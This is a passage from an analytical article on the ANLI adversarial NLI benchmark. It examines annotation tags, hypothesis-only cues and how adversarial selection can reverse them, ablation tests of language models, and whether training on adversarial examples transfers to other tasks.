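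In the figures for all rounds combined, tricky pairs were the hardest for only three of the eight models: ALBERT, the best overall, and the target models from R1 and R2. R3's target did worst on reference, as did the fully trained RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. ELECTRA, a pretrained network like BART, did worst on reasoning. Some of these differences are as small as 0.01.

| ALBERT's average probability for the gold label | R1 | R2 | R3 | All rounds |
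|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Basic | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Reference | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Tricky | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

ALBERT did best on numerical pairs overall (last column), though not in any single round. The overall result is high because a large share of these pairs are in R1, the easiest round. Its poor performance on tricky pairs is more convincing because it appears in every round.

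Four of the finer tags were common but still hard for models: outside facts, working out what a phrase refers to, negation, and changes of grammar or word order. The training set probably contained many examples of these, though nobody tagged it to check. Counting, idioms and implied meanings were also hard, but they are rare in the development sets, so models may have struggled only because they were trained on too few examples.

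The five models trained on all of ANLI also tended to make the same mistakes. Their predictions correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.65, but at only 0.36 to 0.47 with the gold labels.

Models score higher on Wikipedia pairs than on pairs from other genres, but the comparison isn't fair because the pairs mostly come from different rounds. In the 2020 version of their paper, Williams and colleagues found that R3's target model gave the gold label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia pairs and 0.22 to 0.26 on every other genre. All the pairs from other genres came from R3, where writers selected pairs that this kind of model got wrong. Most of the Wikipedia pairs came from R1 and R2, and the model had trained on other pairs from those rounds. ALBERT, which was never a target, had a smaller gap, averaging 0.64 on Wikipedia and 0.52 to 0.60 elsewhere. But it had also trained on R1 and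 R2, and its Wikipedia score includes all the R1 pairs, which are easier.

### Numbers in ANLI, pronouns in MNLI

Williams and colleagues didn't tag MNLI, so a comparison with ANLI has to rely on the words in each dataset. Nie and colleagues counted several kinds of word in the development sets. Each cell gives the percentage of premises that contain such a word, then the percentage of hypotheses.

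| Premises / hypotheses (%) | MNLI matched | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 16 / 8 | 72 / 30 | 73 / 27 | 42 / 15 |
| Time words ("before", "month") | 15 / 7 | 57 / 22 | 56 / 19 | 49 / 11 |
| Pronouns | 37 / 20 | 30 / 9 | 28 / 7 | 60 / 13 |
| Quantifiers ("many", "every") | 21 / 16 | 14 / 10 | 17 / 12 | 38 / 12 |
| Modals ("must", "can") | 17 / 13 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 35 / 14 |
| Negation | 14 / 16 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 10 | 22 / 14 |

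ANLI hypotheses contain more numbers and time words than MNLI hypotheses, but fewer pronouns and quantifiers. Hypotheses in both datasets average about ten words, so these percentages are comparable. Premises are harder to compare because they average 56 words in ANLI and about 20 in MNLI, so any kind of word has more chances to appear in an ANLI premise.

Writers seem to have taken much of their material from the premise. Modals are rare in the premises and hypotheses of R1 and R2, and far more common in those of R3. Nie and colleagues suggest that the higher counts in R3 could be further evidence that their procedure produces harder data with each round. They also acknowledge that the new genres could explain the counts, which seems more likely. A word count is also weak evidence of difficulty, since a sentence containing "can" may be easy to judge.

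MNLI could therefore be a better test than ANLI of some kinds of inference. It has more hypotheses with quantifiers, which are central to formal logic, than any round of ANLI. But in most of these hypotheses the inference may not depend on the quantifier, and only tagging like the linguist's could show whether it does.

### How much of it is deduction?

The reasoning tag's name is misleading, because the linguist used it for the 62% of pairs that need something from outside the text, such as a fact or a sense of what is plausible. Textbook logical steps, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", belong to the basic type, in a group with cause and effect that covers only 2.8% of pairs. Deduction is more common than that, because arithmetic, negation and "and" can also require it, but the 62% figure isn't a measure of how often it is needed.

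Not all pairs with the reasoning tag need extra knowledge, either. The published percentages imply that about 91% of neutral pairs have the tag, compared with 47% of other pairs. In one neutral pair, the premise describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist. The hypothesis is that he "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". The linguist tagged this as plausible, which it is, because politicians often have relatives in politics. But a reader can get the label right by noticing that the premise doesn't mention the brother's politics. The hypothesis's plausibility misled the target model into answering "entailment".

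The lamppost pair does need outside knowledge. The argument from its premise to its hypothesis is short:

1. The motorcyclist hit a lamppost.
2. Lampposts don't move.
3. So this lamppost was stationary.

The deduction is trivial once you assume that lampposts don't move, but the text doesn't say so. The target model answered "neutral", which would be right if readers could use only the text. Both verifiers chose entailment. Yet ANLI's gold label for the disputed pair about limbo is neutral, and "limbo is a dance" is at least as safe an assumption as "lampposts don't move". A model that applied one consistent rule about background knowledge would get one of these two pairs wrong.

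The *Toolbox Murders* pair, which gives the ages of a film and its remake as 41 and 15, combines several kinds of inference, and the linguist gave it tags from four of the five types. Subtracting the dates is deduction, but a reader also has to know the year of writing, which isn't in the text, and guess that the writer meant one title to cover two films. The target model could have failed at any of these steps, so its wrong answer doesn't show that it can't subtract.

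Other pairs also require guessing what the writer meant. One premise describes Bernardo Provenzano as "suspected of having been the head" of a Mafia faction, and the hypothesis that this "was never confirmed" has the gold label entailment. Suspicions can later be confirmed, so the inference works only if you assume that the writer would have mentioned a confirmation. The linguist found implied meanings of this general kind in 4.8% of pairs. Another 6.2% depend on treating what is mentioned in the premise as a complete list.

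### Giving models the missing knowledge

If models fail on ANLI because they don't apply everyday knowledge, stating that knowledge should help. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) tested this on 2,000 pairs each from SNLI and ANLI, using two open-weight language models, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Each model wrote one sentence stating the everyday knowledge that a pair seemed to need. In a separate session, the same model labelled the pair with that sentence added. For comparison, it also labelled the pair without the sentence and gave a short explanation. Because the models wrote their own sentences, the experiment tests whether spelling out what a model already knows helps. It can't show the effect of supplying facts that the model lacked.

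| Accuracy on ANLI (%) | Llama: no statement | Llama: always a statement | Llama: selected statements | gpt-oss: no statement | gpt-oss: always a statement | gpt-oss: selected statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 73.3 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 65.8 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Contradiction | 63.3 | 65.8 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Neutral | 51.4 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 76.1 | 43.0 | 69.5 |
| Overall | 63.3 | 63.8 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 73.5 |

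Adding a statement to every ANLI pair barely changed Llama's overall score and lowered gpt-oss's by about two points. On SNLI, Llama lost about four points and gpt-oss gained about two. Scores for individual labels on ANLI changed much more than the overall scores. Both models got more entailments and contradictions right and far more neutral pairs wrong. A statement that connects the premise to the hypothesis seems to make the models treat a plausible hypothesis as certain, which is the same mistake as in the pair about Karanth's brother.

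Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that without such statements, the models lean towards "neutral". This fits gpt-oss, which did best on neutral pairs when it had no statement, but it fits Llama's ANLI results less well, since neutral was already its weakest label.

Using only selected commonsense statements raised accuracy on ANLI by about four points for Llama and five for gpt-oss. The selection relied on helpfulness ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose instructions included the gold label, so a high rating could mean that a statement pointed to the right answer. Jayaweera and colleagues describe this as an approximation of an oracle and acknowledge that such a signal usually isn't available in practice. The gains are better read as an estimate of what perfect selection might achieve than as evidence that commonsense statements help.

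The same ratings also serve as the measure of whether the statements were factual. By that measure, 57% of gpt-oss's statements for ANLI were good, and 38% of Llama's. But a true statement that didn't help with the label would count as a failure, so the 38% may understate Llama's factual knowledge.

Background knowledge can help or hurt a model's score on ANLI. In one example, the premise is that Maurice Généreux, a doctor, was convicted of assisting a suicide in 1998, before Jack Kevorkian's conviction in 1999. The hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux, and the gold label is contradiction. When given the statement that people can't be influenced by later actions, the model chose contradiction, which was scored as correct. Without the statement, it chose neutral and explained that the premise gives only the order of the convictions. That explanation is correct, so the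 statement raised the model's score but made its reasoning worse.

In the second example, a guide to getting a birth certificate in Connecticut defines immediate family as a "parent, guardian, grandparents, or spouse". The hypothesis is "Immediate family includes siblings", and the gold label is again contradiction. The model answered correctly from the text alone, but changed its answer to neutral when it was also given the statement that siblings usually count as immediate family. That statement is true of families in general, but the label depends on treating the guide's list as complete.

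## Can ANLI be answered from cues?

A model can label an ANLI pair correctly without making any of the inferences the linguist tagged if the hypothesis contains cues to the label. Nie and colleagues checked for such cues with the hypothesis-only baseline, the test that had revealed them in SNLI and MNLI. They trained RoBERTa on three mixtures of data, with and without the premises.

| RoBERTa's training data | Premises? | R1 | R2 | R3 | MNLI matched |
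|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Yes | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | No | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI, MNLI | Yes | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| SNLI, MNLI | No | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 62.0 |
| ANLI | Yes | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 86.3 |
| ANLI | No | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

The cues in SNLI and MNLI do not help a model answer ANLI. A model that learned only those cues scores 62.0% on MNLI but no better than guessing on any round of ANLI.

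ANLI has cues of its own, though. After training on ANLI alone, the hypothesis-only model scores 8 to 18 points above chance. Nie and colleagues call this "slightly above chance", which may be fair for R3 but not for R1, where the model gets half the pairs right.

For the RoBERTa model trained on all the data, seeing the premise adds 31 points on MNLI and 24 on R1, but only 2.6 on R2 and 1.6 on R3, which is within sampling error. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets are so difficult that the best models can't beat a guess from the hypothesis alone. That holds for RoBERTa, the target in both rounds, but not for ALBERT, which wasn't targeted. With the premises, ALBERT scores 12 points higher on R2 and 11 higher on R3 than RoBERTa does without them. RoBERTa's similar scores with and without the premise also don't prove that the full model ignored it, because the two versions may get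 different pairs right.

A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scores 51.9% on MNLI, so some of what it learned works there, even though MNLI's cues fail on ANLI's test sets. The likely reason is that ANLI's training set, unlike its test sets, consists mostly of pairs that a target model labeled correctly, including pairs where a familiar cue pointed to the right label.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) repeated the baseline with T5-XXL, a much larger network, which scored 64.2% on MNLI and 52.6% on ANLI. Contradiction was the easiest label to guess on MNLI (70.2%) and the hardest on ANLI (40.1%). This could be because adversarial collection weakened cues such as negation, or because contradiction is the rarest label in ANLI's training data, which may lead a model trained on it to choose that label less often.

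### How selection can turn a cue around

Suppose writers produce 1,000 hypotheses that contain a negation, of which 600 are contradictions, 200 are neutral and 200 are entailments. The target model answers "contradiction" every time it sees a negation, so it gets the 600 contradictions right and only the other 400 can enter the test set. A new model that follows the same cue scores 0% on those 400. A model that has learned never to answer "contradiction" when there is a negation can guess between the other two labels and score 50% without reading the premises.

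Real models follow a cue only some of the time. Let p be the share of negated hypotheses that are contradictions, f the share on which the target simply follows the cue, and e its error rate on the rest. Among the negated hypotheses that the target gets wrong:

share of contradictions = p(1 − f)e / [ p(1 − f)e + (1 − p)( f + (1 − f)e ) ]

With p = 60% and e = 10%, the result depends heavily on f:

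| How often the target follows the cue | Contradictions among its errors | What a negation now suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | Contradiction, as before |
| 5% of the time | 50% | Contradiction, less strongly |
| One time in six | 33% | Nothing |
| Half the time | 12% | Not a contradiction |
| Always | 0% | Never a contradiction |

Selection therefore removes a cue completely only by coincidence. If the target relies on the cue less than that, some of it survives, and if the target relies on it more, the cue reverses. (This assumes that writers don't change what they write, but a writer who notices the model's weakness for "not" will probably use it in more entailments.)

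Reversal is clear in the Hard part of SNLI, which, like ANLI, consists of pairs that a model got wrong. When *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) combined the hypotheses from these pairs with uninformative premises, RoBERTa scored below random guessing.

In ANLI, the evidence for reversal is much weaker. R1's target had trained on SNLI and MNLI. If selection had reversed most of those datasets' cues, a hypothesis-only model with the same training should score well below chance on R1. It scores 33.1% on R1, almost exactly chance, and 29.4% on R2, slightly further below chance than sampling error would explain. Selection seems to have left most of the old cues with little predictive value, although these averages could hide some cues that reversed and others that survived.

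A reversed cue would also be hard to learn from ANLI's training data, because the target model answered most of those examples correctly.

Cues can also be neutralised more deliberately. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) took a dataset of arguments, negated each claim, reversed its label, and kept both versions, so that each cue occurred equally often with both labels. Adversarial selection would keep only the versions that the target model gets wrong. Editing by hand also carries risks. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that models relied more on negation after training on pairs that people had edited to change the label.

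### What ANLI's own cues might be

Negation can't explain much of the hypothesis-only score on R1, because only 6% of R1's development hypotheses contain a negation. Even if a negation always revealed the label, it would add only four points to the score from random guessing, and the hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on all the data scores 16 points above chance. In R3, 14% of hypotheses contain a negation, so negation could add at most about nine points, which is close to that model's entire advantage over chance on R3.

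Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in hypotheses. It scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds. On R3, RoBERTa without premises does no better than this classifier, so these counts may capture most of what RoBERTa uses there. On R1, RoBERTa without premises scores about seven points higher than the classifier, so it must use subtler cues there.

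The hypothesis-only RoBERTa's advantage over chance could come from the habits of particular writers. Some writers appear only in the test sets, so a model can't learn their habits in training. BERT's shortfall on their pairs grew as it trained on more of the other writers' work, from 0.8 points after R1 to 1.4 after R2 and 4.2 after R3, which is consistent with the model learning those other writers' habits. Nie and colleagues didn't report hypothesis-only scores for the test-only writers. If the hypothesis-only RoBERTa lost four points on their pairs, as the full RoBERTa did, it would still be about nine points above chance, so most of its advantage would come from something else.

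World knowledge is another possible cue. R1 and R2 hypotheses are mostly about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and RoBERTa's pretraining data included Wikipedia. A model that has learned a film's release date may be able to reject a false one without the premise. This would fit the fall in RoBERTa's hypothesis-only score from 49.7% on R1 to 42.8% on R3, where most premises come from other sources, but nobody has tested it directly on RoBERTa.

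### Language models with part of the text missing

The later models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested included eight large language models, none among the strongest of late 2026 and none specially trained on either dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premise, shuffled the words, or deleted every word of one type from both sentences. Without its nouns, "The judge was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the", and a person could hardly judge a hypothesis against it.

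They measured the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survived:

share kept = (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

Some models also tend to give a single answer when the text is damaged. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting each label's average score across all the pairs before picking the model's answer. This raised the share that DeepSeek kept on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

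| Share kept (%), MNLI / ANLI average | Qwen3.8-27B | OLMo 3 32B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise removed | 27 / 15 | 39 / 30 | 26 / 37 | 29 / 33 |
| Nouns removed | 63 / 29 | 70 / 19 | 56 / 26 | 49 / 25 |
| Words shuffled | 46 / 15 | 52 / 2 | 46 / 26 | 42 / 21 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 34 / 17 | 38 / 8 | 31 / 25 | 37 / 23 |
| Numbers removed | 97 / 68 | 98 / 71 | – | – |

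When nouns were removed or words were shuffled, all four models kept much more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Deleting numbers barely lowered performance on MNLI but lowered it by about 30% on ANLI, which fits the linguist's finding that ANLI has many pairs that involve numbers. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the exception to the general pattern. Without nouns, it kept 43% of its performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but this is one model tested on 400 items per task.

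Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think that models do well on damaged MNLI pairs because of cues in the hypotheses. Their evidence from MNLI is mixed. Three open-weight models handled missing nouns better on pairs that the word-counting classifier got right, but the models accessed through companies' servers did not. So they built 316 new pairs from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which no model could have memorised. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid MNLI's best-known cues.

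Removing nouns hurt all eight models less on the MNLI-style pairs, where they kept 50% to 75%, than on the others, where they kept 37% to 57%. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", reversed the order for all seven models tested. This is good evidence that the cues matter, but most pairs had a single volunteer checker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The imitations also had stronger cues than the original, since the word-counting classifier scored 65.5% on them. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found something similar in hypotheses written by GPT-4, on which a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88%, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

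Every model scored at least 93% on the new cue-free pairs when the text was intact, so the models could make these inferences without the cues, even though cues helped them when words were missing. We can't determine from a high MNLI score whether a model used cues or made the inferences without them.

The lower ANLI figures do not prove that ANLI requires more reasoning. Many of its hypotheses depend on a name, a date or a place in a long passage, so deleting the nouns removes the information needed to answer. Performance would fall just as much on pairs that need one simple fact from the premise as on pairs that need a chain of inferences.

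The results are also less favourable to ANLI when the premise is removed than when the nouns are. Without the premise, GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept a larger share of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI. These models hadn't trained on ANLI for the experiment, so they are less likely than RoBERTa to have learned the habits of ANLI's writers, and knowledge of the subject seems a more likely explanation.

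### Answering from memory

Language models sometimes answer from what they know instead of what the premise supports. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by replacing the verb phrase of every premise with a random one, and asking the models separately whether each hypothesis was true. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

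Given random premises, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they labelled the hypothesis true. A manual check found that about a tenth of these premises happened to entail the hypothesis, so some answers counted as wrong were correct.

Changing the names also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of entailments with the original names but only 55% with other well-known names, although the names made no difference to the inference. McKenna and colleagues also split the original pairs by whether the label agreed with the model's belief about the hypothesis. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 when the two agreed and 11 when they didn't. The effect varied a lot, and on an older entailment dataset PaLM scored 87 when they agreed and 83 when they didn't.

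These experiments didn't use ANLI or MNLI, but the habit would likely affect ANLI. If a Wikipedia premise is true, whatever it entails is true and whatever it contradicts is false. Knowing the facts therefore helps a model identify both entailment and contradiction, and counting words wouldn't reveal this. This knowledge doesn't help in the same way with neutral pairs, where the hypothesis may be true but absent from the premise, like the claim that limbo is a dance.

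Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found passages from 72% of R1 premises in the public training data of OLMo 3's predecessor, compared with 21% for MNLI. The hypotheses rarely appeared. Performance on pairs whose premises did appear held up no better when the text was damaged, which is evidence against memorisation of the passages as the main explanation but doesn't rule out more general knowledge. On yes-or-no medical questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any of the evidence meant to support the answers, most likely because they had already learned the answers in training.

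Researchers have tried both to reduce this bias and to use it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, trained models on inferences that are valid but contrary to fact. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite each premise into several statements likely to resemble its training data, and then combined its answers to them.

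Verb frequency is another cue. "She whispered to him" entails "She talked to him", and general verbs like "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones like "whisper". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that verbs in MNLI hypotheses are about 5% more frequent than those in the premises when the label is entailment, and about 5% less frequent otherwise. On a separate test of short statements, Llama-3-70B scored 84 when frequency favored the correct label and 71 when it didn't. The cue is partly legitimate, since inference from the specific to the general is valid, but it fails when the more general word is the rarer one.

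### What happens when graphs replace the text

If the labels depended only on a few simple facts in each text, a model should do well with a list of those facts. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, tested this in September 2026. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each text into simple statements, such as "The girls are in a park".
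2. A second model turns each statement into triples, using 28 permitted relations. "The children are outdoors" becomes "child AtLocation outdoors".
3. The system adds related facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, such as "girl IsA child".
4. A small language model reads only these triples and picks a label.

For comparison, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same small model on the original text.

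| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 91.6 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| Graphs | 89.7 | 56.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| Loss in points | 1.9 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

The small loss on SNLI means that short lists of facts keep nearly everything a model needs to predict the dataset's labels. The lists may still lack information needed for inference, because the model could be relying on the many cues that survive the conversion. For instance, negation has its own relations, and a hypothesis about a sleeping man still contains "sleep". A hypothesis-only version of the graph model would help to show how much of the accuracy comes from such cues, but Boufouss and colleagues don't report one.

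On ANLI, they attribute the loss to information the triples omit. The triples don't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", have no specific relation for comparisons such as "taller than", and drop the "may" from "X may do Y". An adversarial hypothesis can easily depend on such a detail. Adding about 600,000 training pairs from MNLI and FEVER raised the ANLI scores by only 0.6 points on average, so a shortage of data probably isn't the main problem.

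However, some of the loss comes from faulty conversion. The first model got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI sentences, and limits on the number of statements and triples can cut facts from long passages. Boufouss and colleagues didn't measure how many facts were lost this way. The ANLI scores also come from single training runs, though gaps of 9 to 14 points are too large for this to matter much.

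The loss therefore measures how much useful information the triples omit, not how much reasoning ANLI requires. Telling "since 1953" from "in 1953" takes very little reasoning, but a model can't do it if the triples represent both phrases the same way.

Boufouss and colleagues also point out that their graph model roughly matches RoBERTa's published scores on R2 and R3 without seeing any text. But even without the premises, RoBERTa scored 46.3% on R2 and 42.8% on R3. The graph model does no better than this on R2 and only 3.5 points better on R3, so its scores on these rounds are little evidence that it compared the two graphs.

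## Does training on adversarial examples teach models to reason?

Nie and colleagues collected ANLI to train models as well as to test them. Models trained on ANLI score much higher on it, but they could do so by learning its writers' habits or what Wikipedia passages usually contain. A gain on tests built differently would be better evidence of reasoning. So would a comparison with models trained on ordinary examples about the same passages, which smaller studies have made with other data.

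### Swapping ANLI into the training data

Nie and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data. SNLI and MNLI together have about 943,000 training pairs. They replaced about 163,000 of these with ANLI's training pairs and trained RoBERTa on the result. They also made the same swap in a smaller training set.

| RoBERTa's training data (accuracy on development sets, %) | R1 | R2 | R3 | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
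|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, SNLI and MNLI only | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| Smaller set, part replaced by ANLI | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Full set, SNLI and MNLI only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Full set, part replaced by ANLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

The ANLI scores rose by 9 to 28 points, while the SNLI and MNLI scores moved by half a point at most, which is within sampling error. Nie and colleagues write that the adversarial data also improves performance on SNLI and MNLI, but the figures support only the weaker claim that it does no harm. That still means about a sixth of the older data was redundant.

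The rise on ANLI is harder to interpret because ANLI's training and development pairs share the same kinds of passages and many of the same writers, while SNLI and MNLI use different kinds of passages and different writers. Training on ordinary, non-adversarial hypotheses about ANLI's kinds of passages might have produced some of the same gain.

Nie and colleagues also compared training on equal amounts of verified model errors and unverified pairs from ANLI. The verified errors were far more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unverified pairs did no better than chance. But the development sets contain only verified errors, so the comparison favours training on verified errors.

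### Better with numbers, no better with distractions

The stress tests by Naik and colleagues come from a different source. Nie and colleagues used them to test RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI, after tuning each model on some of the stress tests' data. They also tested the models on the Hard part of SNLI.

| Test (matched version where there are two) | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
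| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| SNLI Hard | 84.5 | 84.7 |

They conclude that ANLI appears particularly useful for antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation and word overlap. Their table supports this for antonyms and numerical reasoning. On negation and word overlap, RoBERTa beats the older models in the table, which scored about 50%, but it does equally well when trained without ANLI.

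The gain on numerical reasoning is the best sign that ANLI taught a skill that carries over. The gain is also consistent with the linguist's tags, which show that numbers are common in the R1 and R2 development pairs. Numbers are probably common in the training pairs too. But any training set with that many dates and quantities might have had the same effect, even if its writers weren't trying to fool a model.

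In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of swap, this time starting from MNLI alone. They then ran RoBERTa on several tests, including HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut.

| RoBERTa's training data (accuracy, %) | HANS | GLUE diagnostics | QNLI | BIG-Bench | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 78.1 | 68.5 | 52.7 | 64.7 | 32.4 |
| MNLI, part replaced by FEVER | 76.5 | 66.8 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 35.7 |
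| MNLI, part replaced by ANLI | 79.9 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 54.6 |
| MNLI plus ANLI | 77.9 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 53.8 |
| ANLI alone | 80.6 | 65.7 | – | 77.1 | 55.2 |

The GLUE diagnostics are expert-chosen sentences that cover many features of language. In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the BIG-Bench test combines four small entailment datasets. Chance accuracy is 50% on HANS, QNLI and the BIG-Bench test, which each have two labels.

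ANLI barely changed the HANS score, which rose two points when ANLI replaced part of MNLI and didn't change when ANLI was added to MNLI. Training on HANS's own templates, by contrast, had raised BERT's score to 100%. ANLI's writers were free to attack any weakness, but they evidently didn't write enough examples targeting the one HANS tests to remove it.

The gains on QNLI (16 points) and BIG-Bench (8 points) are more impressive. ANLI and QNLI both use Wikipedia text, which could explain the QNLI gain. FEVER is a rough control for this because it also uses Wikipedia, but its writers had no live model to beat. Swapping it in raised QNLI by only 4 points and lowered BIG-Bench by 6, which favours ANLI, although FEVER's claims are also simpler.

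### Training on inference before another task

Researchers also train models on NLI data before training them on the task they care about. If adversarial examples teach general skills, training on them first should help more than training on ordinary examples first. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested this in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* with the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, which include answering questions about a text, choosing the more likely cause of an event and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses.

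| Warm-up data (average SuperGLUE score) | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| All of MNLI (393,000 pairs) | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| SNLI, MNLI and ANLI together (1.1 million) | 70.4 | 68.1 |
| 8,500 pairs from MNLI | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| 8,500 pairs from SNLI, MNLI and ANLI together | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| 8,500 new pairs, written by MNLI's method | 72.2 | 67.7 |

Bowman and colleagues call the combined dataset "ANLI", and report that it transfers better than MNLI at full size but worse when the two are equally small. The small-sample result is weak evidence against adversarial data, because only about 15% of the combined pairs come from ANLI's own collection, or roughly 1,250 of the 8,500 sampled. About half of the sample is SNLI's photo captions, which could easily explain a slightly lower score. The differences are also only about half a point, and repeated runs of the same set-up often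 varied by nearly as much.

So the experiment provides little evidence about adversarial examples. But training set size seems unimportant for this purpose, since RoBERTa did better with 8,500 MNLI pairs than with all 393,000.

### Writers assigned at random

ANLI has no control group, but Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included one in their study of question answering, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Crowdworkers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked each answer in the text. The researchers randomly assigned workers to try to fool a BERT model, try to fool an ELECTRA model, or write questions without a model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 per passage. Workers who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they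 could double their pay.

Randomly assigning writers to groups removes most of the doubts about ANLI. The groups used the same passages, so any differences between the resulting datasets come from the live model and its bonuses.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets from the BERT group's passages, each with about 11,300 questions. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions the BERT group wrote, and the third was a random sample from the group with no model. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers matched the expected words exactly.

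| RoBERTa tested on (exact match, %) | Questions that fooled BERT | All attempts to fool BERT, sampled | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions, aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Earlier adversarial questions, aimed at BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Earlier adversarial questions, aimed at BiDAF, an older model | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Average of 11 other question sets | 38.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

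Training on adversarial questions helped models on other adversarial questions, including some aimed at different models, but hurt them on most other tests. The harm was greater for BERT, which did significantly worse on nine of the twelve out-of-domain sets after training on the questions that had fooled it. It lost more than ten points on six of these.

DROP, one of the twelve, goes against the pattern. It requires arithmetic and was also collected adversarially. In samples of 100 questions, 7 of those written without a model needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of those written to try to fool BERT. The writers had apparently noticed that BERT was bad with numbers. As with ANLI's effect on the stress tests, the model got better with numbers after training on data that contained more of them.

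The averages in the last row suggest that most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. Training on those questions lowered RoBERTa's average by more than seven points, while training on a random sample of attempts lowered it by less than three. As with ANLI's test sets, the likely reasons are that the successful questions exclude everything BERT could already answer and contain more of the writers' mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues had people check only about a fifth of the questions.

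ANLI's training set includes examples that failed to fool the model, and verifiers checked the ones that seemed to succeed, so it avoids the worst of both problems. Researchers also usually train models on ANLI together with SNLI and MNLI. When Kaushik and colleagues added adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones, the disadvantage of adversarial data disappeared on some out-of-domain sets, though adding ordinary questions was still often better.

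### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues thought that earlier studies had stopped after too few rounds. In the first rounds, writers may find a few peculiar weaknesses in the model. As the model improves, they have to find other weaknesses, and after enough rounds their examples might cover most of what the task requires.

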